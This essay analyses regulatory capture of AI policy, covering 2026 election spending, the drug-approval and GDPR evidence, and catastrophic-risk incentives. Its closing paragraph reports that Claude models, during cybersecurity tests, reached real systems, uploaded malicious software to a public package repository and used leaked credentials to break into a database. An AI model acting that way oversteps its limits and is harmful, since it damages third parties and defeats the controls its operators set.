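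One weakness is that the model can also explain low barriers if lobbies represent nearly everyone, because their demands would then cancel out. Goldberg and Maggi estimated that 84 to 88 per cent of people were represented by a lobby, which seems far too high, though the margin of error was wide. Later researchers have found more realistic shares and still estimated a large weight on welfare, but results vary with the method, and at least one method gave a larger weight on contributions than on welfare.

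Taken at face value, a β of 0.98 would mean that officials' motives are a minor problem for AI regulation. Suppose the official who approves releases has this β, and the developer is the only group with a lobby. She gives the developer's gain an extra weight of about 0.02. She would refuse any release with an external variance above 0.101, compared with 0.099 for the welfare-maximising planner. She would approve the release with a variance of 0.5 only if her β were below 0.19.

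Two reasons count against applying the trade estimate to AI. First, Goldberg and Maggi inferred concern for welfare from low barriers, so anything else that kept barriers low, such as fear of retaliation, would have raised their estimate. Second, W covers only the country's own residents. A government could have a β of 1 and still approve a release that mostly harms foreigners, as the home government did in the example with 90 households abroad.

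More importantly, trade officials knew fairly well what a quota cost, while nobody knows how much harm a new AI model will do. An industry can therefore get what it wants by changing an official's estimate instead of paying her. If the developer convinces the official that the variance is 0.05 when it is really 0.5, she will expect each licence to be worth 4.95 to society and approve the release. Society then loses 40.5 per licence, even though she took no money and cared almost entirely about the public.

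### What experts and newspapers report

Experts on AI policy also think companies rely more on persuasion than on payment. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in early 2024, before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy, and asked which were most relevant to AI.

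Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control over information in nine. Donations and gifts came up as important at the time in only four.

The interviewees gave examples of agenda-setting. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the country lose a race with China, and they published their own safety policies, which could then become the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer complained that companies like to move the discussion to technical details, where they know far more than anyone in government, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

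These numbers do not measure how strong each kind of influence is. An expert who mentions agenda-setting may think it changes policy a little or a lot, and seeing a table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through people they knew, and deliberately excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They distinguish influence from capture, which requires a policy outcome against the public interest. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured.

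Such an outcome is hard to identify because people disagree about what the public interest is. The interviewees suggested 14 goals for AI regulation. Nearly all wanted to prevent harm, but some of the other goals, such as protecting rights and encouraging innovation, can conflict. Two people who weigh those goals differently could therefore disagree about whether the industry had captured a given law, which is the aggregation problem again.

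Influence can also fade quickly. In 2024, one interviewee thought politicians sided with AI executives partly because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, October 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability".

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers and the public should treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery and exaggerating what AI can do. Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

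That total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection they had put together because the articles dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI policy from three periods around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively.

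The categories are also hard to apply. Before discussing their differences, the two readers recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms are not capture in Wei and colleagues' sense. One of the most frequent was disregarding existing law, for example on copyright or privacy. A company that breaks a law may do great harm without changing the law or influencing the people who enforce it.

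Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure the extent of capture, and their design would not allow it. They do not compare AI companies with another industry, or the 249 instances with policy disputes that AI companies lost, so readers cannot tell whether AI companies have more influence than farmers or hospitals. The list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator should look.

### What the money bought in 2026

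Campaign spending is easier to measure, because American law requires the groups that do most of the spending to report it. Much of the money passes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counts $250 million of spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs in the 2026 federal elections. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170.5 million of this, leaving about $80 million for AI groups.

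If Congress weighed contributions as Goldberg and Maggi estimated for 1983, $80 million would buy only policies that cost the public about $1.6 million in total. Donors presumably expected more than that. They may have hoped to change who sat in Congress instead of buying favours from its existing members, or they may have wanted to frighten members. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage to lawmakers' fear of them. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so spending records can understate this kind of influence.

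The AI money also went to both sides of the debate over regulation. The largest group, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage regulation. Anthropic backed a rival network, Public First, which supported AI safety rules. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI bill and was running for Congress. According to an Intercept analysis of federal records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

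Bores lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, but his defeat was not a clear win for opponents of regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Micah Lasher, who beat him, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Bores had taken a similar position. The spending may still have discouraged legislators elsewhere from writing AI bills, though that effect is hard to measure.

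Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by the autumn, AI super PACs were changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

In November, Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it had entered, the Senate race in South Carolina (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). AI groups had spent nearly $4.1 million there supporting the Republican Darline Graham through her primary runoff and the general election. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. However,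 most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency, including more than $64 million in Ohio.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (reported in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Public First opposed those efforts, and the Democrats won so many seats that most Republicans in close races would probably have struggled whoever supported them. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote (cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

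Some of the safety groups' successes may owe as much to the Democratic wave as Leading the Future's defeat does. Public First opposed a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, but it also spent $960,000 supporting an Alabama Republican in a primary, and that candidate lost in November.

Win rates are even less informative if a group chooses easy races. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, advertised victories in 86 of the 93 races it entered. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. If it had stayed out of the competitive races, it would have had a perfect record without changing any results.

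The midterms are therefore weak evidence about how much money can achieve in general, but they show that it has limits. Callander predicts that an industry's political power will grow with its revenue. He lists public sympathy as a separate source of power, though, and AI companies had much less sympathy than money. Voters also passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres. People who live near a proposed data centre are the kind of small group with a lot at stake that Olson expected to organise. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape some important races, even though few voters called data centres their main concern.

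Hashim now expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, perhaps one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. The president would still have to sign it. Such a law would be a clear defeat for Leading the Future, but not necessarily for every large AI company.

### Weak rules or strict ones

People who warn that companies will capture AI policy often fear opposite outcomes. Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep competitors out. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules, or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said the argument about barriers to entry doesn't apply to "billion-dollar training runs", presumably because hardly anyone can afford to enter the market anyway.

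A law can also be weak for some companies and strict for others. One interviewee worried that developers of general-purpose models would escape the rules while the businesses that use their models had to comply. If a hospital became responsible for every error in a diagnostic system, the company that built the underlying model would have less reason to fix it, and might welcome the law even though it was strict on the hospital.

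The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere supporters and self-interested ones can back the same strict rule. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American towns. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers benefited without having to defend it in public or cooperate with the Baptists.

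AI safety rules could attract a similar coalition. Suppose a law would make every developer spend $10 million a year on safety tests. A small developer making $8 million a year in profit would have to close, and a larger rival would earn an extra $15 million a year in profit from its customers. After paying for its own tests, the rival would still gain $5 million a year, so it would support the law whether or not the tests prevented any harm.

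The larger company's support is therefore no evidence of whether the tests are worthwhile. If they do prevent $1 billion of harm, Congress should require them despite the company's motives. Congress could also give the small developer a subsidy of a little over $2 million, which would keep it in business and remove the larger company's gain. A bootlegger's support is a reason to examine how a rule is written, and sometimes to rewrite it.

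Until recently, weak rules seemed the more likely result of industry pressure on AI. Leading the Future wanted less regulation, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for the strictest duties. Then, in September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Strict rules that favour the largest companies therefore deserve more attention now than they did in 2024.

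### The charge against Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a plan for regulating frontier developers in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported in early December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Amodei's plan would require risk assessments and independent audits, put outside evaluators inside the companies, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also get the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture.

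There is a reasonable case for suspicion. Audits and assessments, like the safety tests in the example above, would be hardest for small developers to afford. A government that can block a release also controls something valuable, and Anthropic already has better access to officials than a start-up would. Companies can also gain from a rule that slows them all without shutting anyone out. Each spends heavily on its next model partly because its rivals do, so such a rule could save them all money.

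But the plan would also restrict Anthropic, because a power to block dangerous models would first affect the companies with the most capable ones. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and investors might pay less for a company that the government could stop from training its next product. Congress could easily deal with the expense of audits by exempting small developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

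Whether the waiting period protects the leading company's advantage depends on how Congress writes it. Suppose the leader reaches a certain level of capability in January and its closest rival reaches it in July. If every company must wait 90 days on reaching that level, the leader keeps its six-month advantage. If the wait applies only to a model stronger than any already in use, the rival avoids it, and the advantage shrinks to about three months.

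The support of OpenAI and Google DeepMind makes it less likely that the plan is designed to help Anthropic beat its main competitors, but all three are established companies and could benefit together at the expense of newer ones. A slowdown imposed by a binding rule could raise their profits and still benefit society if competition is making them take risks that none would choose alone.

Behavioural symmetry also applies to those who make the accusation. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some who warn about capture when the warning suits their business, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Sacks came to the White House from technology investing and belongs to an administration that prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. This doesn't make him wrong, just as Amodei's position at Anthropic doesn't make his plan bad.

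Sacks's charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Amodei's plan is not yet policy. The charge is better understood as a prediction of what Congress would enact, and amendments could make it true or false.

### How to recognise sincere support

A company's public statements are poor evidence of its motives, because a sincere company and a self-serving one can have equally good reasons to praise a rule that benefits them. How the company responds when the rule stops being profitable is better evidence.

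In the testing example, the larger company would gain $5 million a year from a law that closed its small rival. Once Congress subsidised the rival, the law would cost the larger company $10 million a year and shut nobody out. Suppose a legislator thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or self-serving. If a sincere company would support the amended law 60 per cent of the time, and a self-serving one only 5 per cent, then its support should raise her confidence that it is sincere from 50 to about 92 per cent. (The figures are invented, and a clever company might support a costly rule to build a reputation.)

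Congress could amend Amodei's plan to exempt small developers, apply the wait only to whichever company is ahead, and let an independent court review any decision to block a model. The charge of capture would be much harder to believe if Anthropic supported those changes, and would look stronger if it objected to all of them without a good safety reason.

Whether a company's policy stance changes with its competitive position is also useful evidence. A developer that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to want everyone to stop, and one that is ahead may want to preserve its lead. Competitive advantage is a less likely motive if a company supports the same rule whether it is leading or behind, and a more likely one if its stance changes every time a rival releases a better model.

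If a company wants a slowdown but doesn't take cheap precautions, such as letting outsiders inspect a model before release, it is fair to ask why. It is less fair to ask why it doesn't take expensive ones alone, because it might lose its customers while other companies continued. Like one of Friedman's spearmen, who wants the whole line to stand firm but has reason to run, it could sincerely want every company to slow down and still have reason not to do so itself.

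Private lobbying may be the best evidence available. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company might praise a bill at a hearing while its lobbyists ask for a threshold high enough to exempt its own models or low enough to cover a rival's. American lobbying disclosures show roughly how much companies spend and on which issues, but not the wording they ask for. Congress could require companies to publish every amendment they request, so that anyone could compare those requests with what their executives had said.

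## Whether past regulation improved on the markets it corrected

An agency can face heavy lobbying and still do more good than harm, so evidence of influence does not show whether regulation works. Economists have measured the effects of regulation directly, mostly in older industries. Their conclusions can conflict because they compare regulation with different baselines.

Suppose a clean-air rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, while a pollution tax could bring the same benefits at a cost of 40. The rule leaves people 40 better off than no regulation would, but 20 worse off than the tax would. Economists could reasonably disagree about whether the rule succeeded, depending on which alternative they compare it with.

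### Adding up the record

In *Government Failure versus Market Failure*, Winston (2006) reviewed the academic research on American policies meant to correct market failures. He left out most of the government's own studies because outside scholars had not checked them. He looked for both successes and failures but found few successes. He concluded that government failure costs the American economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year and may cost considerably more than market failure.

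Winston's count of government failures includes policies like the clean-air rule in the example, which does better than the market but worse than another policy would have.

His total also provides little evidence about safety rules. The annual losses with a definite dollar figure in his summary table add up to between $66 billion and $82 billion. About $51 billion of this comes from how governments price and build roads, airports and public transport, and the rest from farm price supports, tariffs and import quotas.

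His findings on health, safety and the environment are more relevant to AI, and they vary a lot. Two studies with different methods found that enforcement by the federal workplace safety agency prevents only 2 to 3 per cent of injuries. Aircraft noise standards cost airlines $5 billion more than they were worth to homeowners. The hazardous waste clean-up programme spent 95 per cent of its money on projects that removed 0.5 per cent of the cancer risk.

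Air pollution rules did better. Pollution fell noticeably after the Clean Air Act of 1970, and Winston thinks the most reasonable estimates show a small net benefit. He is more impressed by the trading system that the government introduced for sulphur dioxide in 1990. A power company could cut its own emissions or buy allowances from another company that had made deeper cuts. Trading met the same pollution standard at a cost 25 to 34 per cent lower than under ordinary rules, which saved $700 million to $800 million a year. This supports the view that better rules can improve results even if the officials stay the same.

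Winston also finds that externalities have caused serious problems that justified intervention, while market power and poor information seem to have caused much smaller losses. His review therefore counts less against the externality argument for regulating AI than its overall conclusion suggests.

Official figures look much better for regulation. The White House budget office (OMB)'s *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) covers rules issued in fiscal year 2023. Agencies estimated both benefits and costs for 19 of the 58 major rules from the executive branch, with annual benefits of $49 billion to $78 billion at a cost of $15 billion to $19 billion. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government’s Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025), which examined the draft report, found that five environmental rules accounted for nearly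 half of the benefits.

These figures compare each rule with having no such rule, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to regulate. But they are mostly forecasts by the agencies that wrote the rules. An agency that wants its rule approved has a reason to make it look better than it is, which an ideal regulator would not have. Agencies also often assume that everyone will comply. If a later rule improves compliance and claims the same benefits, the total counts them twice. The totals can also be too low because, as OMB notes, agencies have trouble putting a dollar value on benefits such as privacy.

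The figures do not depend only on the president's politics. During Donald Trump's first term, while the administration was urging agencies to cut rules, it published a report that put the annual benefits of a decade of major rules at $287 billion to $911 billion, according to The Hill's *WH quietly issues report to Congress showing benefits of regulations*.

More recent official figures have the opposite bias, because they count only costs, which makes repealing any rule look like a gain. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) estimated that repealing the Biden administration's rules would add 0.29 percentage points to annual economic growth for 20 years. It assumed that the rules brought no market benefits, and acknowledged that this assumption was "surely violated in practice". The government also says that it saved $211.8 billion in regulatory costs in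 fiscal year 2025, though the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) asks whether this was real deregulation or housekeeping.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

Many proposals for testing and approving AI models resemble the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medicines. A 1938 law required companies to satisfy the agency that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, nearly all of them in Europe, Congress also required proof that a new drug works.

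A drug regulator can approve a drug that is harmful or useless, or reject or delay one that would have helped. Officials have reason to fear the first mistake more. People harmed by an approved drug can often find out what hurt them, and Congress can ask who approved it. When someone dies while a useful drug is still under review, people usually blame the disease. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore be too cautious, like the official in the earlier example who counted harm twice.

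Events in 2005 fit this account. After Merck and Pfizer withdrew the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the drugs the FDA approved in the first half of the year had taken almost twice as long to win approval as those approved in the same period of 2004. The agency also issued five times as many of its most serious warnings. Winston suspects political motives, though he notes that the two periods may have involved different kinds of drugs.

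Patients can also put pressure on officials who delay approvals. AIDS activists and others complained loudly about slow approvals, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency approved 170 drugs with a new active ingredient from 1985 to 1992, and 259 over the next eight years. The bias towards caution is therefore weaker when the people waiting know what they are missing and can organise.

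Sam Peltzman, who later revised Stigler's theory of regulation, published the best-known study of the 1962 law in 1973. He counted an average of about 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he also found that the law doubled the cost of developing a drug but did not reduce the share of new drugs that were ineffective. He estimated the net cost of the sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300 million to $400 million a year.

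The finding about ineffective drugs is central to his case. Suppose that 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective both before and after the law. The fall from 42 to 16 new drugs a year would then consist of about 2.6 ineffective drugs and 23.4 effective ones. Losing them all would be a net benefit only if an ineffective drug did more than nine times as much harm as an effective one did good.

Comparing the years before and after a law cannot show that the law caused the whole change. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. Comparisons with other countries partly address this problem. Winston reports that drugs the FDA eventually approved reached Americans several years after they reached patients in countries such as Britain.

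Peltzman also compared strict regulation with milder regulation, since the FDA already reviewed the safety of new drugs before 1962. If he was right, Congress should have kept the older rules, but it does not follow that the market would have done better with no rules.

In 2006, Winston wrote that researchers had still not measured how many lives the FDA saves by keeping harmful drugs off the market. He argued that nobody could justify the remaining costs of its reviews without that estimate. But abolishing the reviews would be just as hard to justify without it.

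Some later evidence supports relaxing particular rules. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier entry for generic drug makers lowered prices after 2017, and that consumers gained more from the lower prices than they lost from the innovation this discouraged. It also finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### How strict a drug regulator should be

The usual statistical standard for a drug trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do patients the least harm. It is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard much too strict, and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which makes it too lax.

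An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the calculation in detail. It gives each disease a severity score between 0 and 1, based on how much death and disability the disease causes among people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of a useless drug count as a harm of 0.07 per patient. Rejecting a useful drug is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one for pancreatic cancer, but slightly less bad than approving a useless one for prostate cancer.

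The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug has 1,027 patients in each of its two groups. With the best threshold for this trial, a regulator would approve 279 out of 1,000 useless drugs and reject only 12 out of 1,000 useful ones. With the usual threshold, it would approve 25 of the useless drugs and reject 191 of the useful ones. Using the usual threshold would prevent 254 × 0.07 = 18 units of harm by keeping out another 254 useless drugs, but it would cause 179 × 0.71 = 127 units of harm by rejecting another 179 useful ones.

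The usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the 2015 version and too lax for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. A list of less deadly diseases would presumably include more for which the standard is too lax.

Montazerhodjat and Lo do not report a comparison between the FDA's standard and having no approval system, but their model also allows one. The table applies their formula and inputs to 1,000 useless and 1,000 useful drugs for each disease. It includes the harm to patients from ineffective treatment during the trial and from waiting for the trial to finish, and it uses the best trial size for each threshold.

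| Rule | Harm, pancreatic cancer | Harm, prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 61 | 7 |
| Usual 2.5 per cent threshold | 81 | 7 |
| Sell every drug without a trial | 70 | 70 |

For prostate cancer, the usual standard is slightly too lax, but it does about a tenth as much harm as allowing everything to be sold. For pancreatic cancer, it does more harm than allowing everything to be sold. The same rule can therefore be much better than the market for some patients and worse for others.

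The result for pancreatic cancer is fragile. The model assumes that half of the drugs tested work, and if fewer than about 46 per cent do, the usual standard is better than selling every drug tested. It also assumes that doctors would learn nothing about which drugs work if companies stopped running trials, and that side effects do the same harm for every drug, although some drugs are far more dangerous than others.

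The FDA has been slow to adopt Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the agency published guidance on these methods for medical devices in 2010 but did not do the same for drugs until recently. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach in the new draft guidance still sets the standard by the chance of approving an ineffective drug.

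### Apps and the price of privacy

The drug approval process delays products that companies have already developed. Regulation can also discourage companies from developing products at all, which is harder to see. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people more control over their personal data and put new duties on any business that handles it.

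*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47 per cent.

The apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3 per cent, so few people would have missed them. The fall in new apps probably did more damage, because developers can rarely tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, whereas the law would have deterred mainly weak apps if developers could predict success. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32 per cent of the value they get from apps, or 17.5 per cent if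 developers can partly predict success, as the figures for successful apps suggest.

It is hard to know how much of this the law caused. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at about the same time. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not drop similarly. Janßen and colleagues also found that apps from six countries outside the EU disappeared at about the same rate as apps from inside it. Either the law affected developers almost everywhere, or something else caused many of the exits.

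The evidence on new apps is stronger, because their number also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. However, a slowdown across the whole app market could explain the fall, and there is no unaffected region to compare with. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in 11 said they had developed an app and then decided not to launch it, which suggests that the law had at least some effect.

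The estimate of consumers' losses leaves out the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect, but Janßen and colleagues make a rough separate comparison. The average app requested 1.42 sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location, before the law and 1.32 afterwards, so someone with 45 apps would grant 4.5 fewer. Earlier estimates of the value of avoiding each permission range from $0.25 to $2.50 a year. The gain in privacy is therefore worth between $1.13 and $11.25, compared with a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps.

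This comparison is not conclusive. With the smaller loss of 17.5 per cent, the cost falls to about $16 per user, not far above the highest value for privacy. Janßen and colleagues have little confidence in their dollar estimates of what apps are worth to consumers. Permissions measure only part of what the law protects, since it also gave people rights to see and delete their data. The study gives good reason to think the law had a hidden cost, but it cannot show whether the law was worth having, and Janßen and colleagues do not claim it can.

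### How far these cases resemble frontier AI

| Case | Number of firms or products | Speed of change | Measuring the harm | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Hundreds of power plants | Slow | Instruments can measure emissions | Government can tighten the limit |
| New drugs | Many companies | A drug stays the same for decades | Trials can measure common effects | Companies can withdraw a drug |
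| Phone apps | Millions of apps | Fast | Privacy is hard to value | Stores can remove an app, but not recover leaked data |
| Frontier AI | A few leading developers | New models within months | Tests can measure some dangerous abilities | Depends on how the developer releases the model |

The findings on apps apply poorly to the companies that train frontier models. A rule that halves the number of new products does the most damage where many small developers are trying ideas and nobody knows which will succeed. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, with or without regulation. But thousands of businesses build products on those models, and they resemble app developers. The study is therefore a better argument for exempting these businesses from costly duties than for leaving frontier developers unregulated.

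Because AI advances quickly, a model that waited two years for approval would be obsolete before anyone could use it, whereas a drug delayed that long may still help patients for decades. But AI users can usually keep using the previous model while they wait, whereas a patient with pancreatic cancer may have no good alternative. In the calculation by Isakov and colleagues, a less urgent need justifies a stricter standard. A standard for AI could therefore reasonably be strict about danger, as long as the tests are quick.

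Drugs and frontier AI also differ in who bears the risk. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug accepts the side effects in return for a chance of living longer, which is a strong reason to let him try it. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients there never agreed to the risk. Drug approval deals mainly with buyers who know too little about a product, but the main argument for regulating frontier AI concerns harm to outsiders. In this respect AI is closer to air pollution, where Winston found the case for intervention stronger.

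The sulphur trading system worked well partly because regulators could measure what each plant emitted, but no instrument can measure how much catastrophic risk a model adds. A drug-style trial would not solve this problem, because if a product causes a disaster for one user in 10,000, a test on 1,027 people has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. Evaluators can test directly for some dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but they then have to judge how often people would use those abilities and how much damage would follow.

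Whether an AI model can be withdrawn depends on how the developer released it. Companies withdrew ten drugs from the American market for safety reasons between 1998 and 2001, which limited the harm from approving them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it, although it cannot undo an attack that has already happened. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall them all. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore stronger for publishing weights than for offering the same model as an online service.

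## Whether firms or governments handle catastrophic AI risk better

People could survive most of the harm from published model weights and then sue or change the law. Some AI researchers fear a catastrophe after which nobody could do either. Harm that is very large, permanent and global changes the comparison between companies and governments because it removes some of the usual reasons for trusting each.

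### What a market leaves out

Liability makes companies careful because they expect to pay the people they injure. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no victims left to pay and no court to enforce payment. Insurance has the same problem. Limited liability further weakens the incentive to be careful by capping what a developer can lose.

Safety work also benefits people who don't pay for it. If a developer learns how to keep its models under control and shares the method, it protects its rivals and people abroad, but it can't protect even its own customers from a careless rival. Suppose four companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe and a fifth has a 10 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 17 per cent. If the four careful companies cut their own risk to 0.5 per cent each, the total is still about 12 per cent.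 If a rule instead cut only the fifth company's risk, to 2 per cent, the total would be less than 10 per cent.

In most markets, customers can escape a careless company by buying from a careful one. With catastrophic AI risk, they would remain in danger unless enough customers switched to force the careless company to stop.

### The farmer and the shareholder

On time horizons, Tabarrok gave the example of a retiring farmer who looks after his soil because he wants a good price for the land. A shareholder who plans to sell next year has a similar reason to care about the company's later prospects. If investors discount the future at 7 per cent a year, a loss expected in 20 years lowers today's share price by about a quarter of the loss. A politician who will retire in four years may give the same loss no weight. Tabarrok is right that investors can take a longer view than politicians when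 the damage is slow and the company will eventually have to pay for it.

The reply is that a share price cannot carry losses that nobody survives to pay for. This is mostly right, but the price does carry one such loss, the end of the company itself. Suppose a shareholder's stake is worth $10 million if the company is careful and $12 million if it hurries. Hurrying adds a chance p of a catastrophe that kills everyone and makes the shares worthless. It raises the expected value of her stake if

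12 × (1 − p) > 10,

which is true whenever p is below one in six. If she also values her own life at $10 million, she should accept a chance of up to one in 11.

Suppose the company has 10,000 such shareholders, who together would gain $20 billion. Hurrying would put about eight billion lives at risk. Even at a very low value of $1 million per life, the world should refuse to let the company hurry unless the added risk is below one in 400,000.

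A pension saver with $1,000 in the same company would gain only $200, so she should refuse any risk above about one in 50,000. Small shareholders therefore have reason to want much more caution than large ones. But they don't run the company, and they seldom know what it is doing, for the reason Downs gave about voters. One company's restraint would also do little to reduce the risk if its rivals hurried on. The main weakness of markets here is that the people in control bear so little of the loss, however far ahead they plan.

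### Votes, borders and power

Tabarrok expected governments to ignore catastrophic risk because foreigners and future people cannot vote. The same invented figures suggest that borders matter less for extinction, which would also kill a government's own citizens, than for smaller harms such as AI fraud, which can fall mostly on people abroad. A government that counted only 340 million Americans, at $1 million each, should still let the company hurry only if the risk was below one in 17,000. That threshold is much laxer than the world's, but more than a thousand times as strict as the large shareholder's.

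A government's desire for power weakens this reasoning more. If the government thought that leading the world in AI was worth $10 trillion in security and influence, it would accept a risk of almost 3 per cent. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Two governments that each fear the other's lead could both accept risks that neither would take without a rival.

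The legal scholar Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this fear is already weakening safety rules. He rejects three assumptions behind the belief that a country must give up regulation to win the AI race: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that being ahead makes a country safer. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

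If a lead lasts only months, $10 trillion is probably far too much to pay for it. This is a good answer to a government that thinks it can win the race permanently, but it is less convincing to one that expects even a short lead to be decisive, for example because each model helps to build the next. Abiri's claim that good rules often help innovation also relies partly on environmental regulation. The number of new apps fell after the GDPR, which is a reason not to assume that AI rules would help innovation.

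Officials also have private reasons to want to survive. Seth Herd, commenting on Tabarrok's post, pointed out that at least some of them care about their children and grandchildren. He thought very few people in government had understood the argument about extinction. If he was right, ignorance explained much of the inaction in 2024, and governments could change course faster than a theory based only on elections would predict.

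### What the companies did in 2026

None of the AI incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe, so they are only an indirect test of how firms or governments would handle one. They do provide some evidence of what developers know about their models and what they will give up for safety.

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

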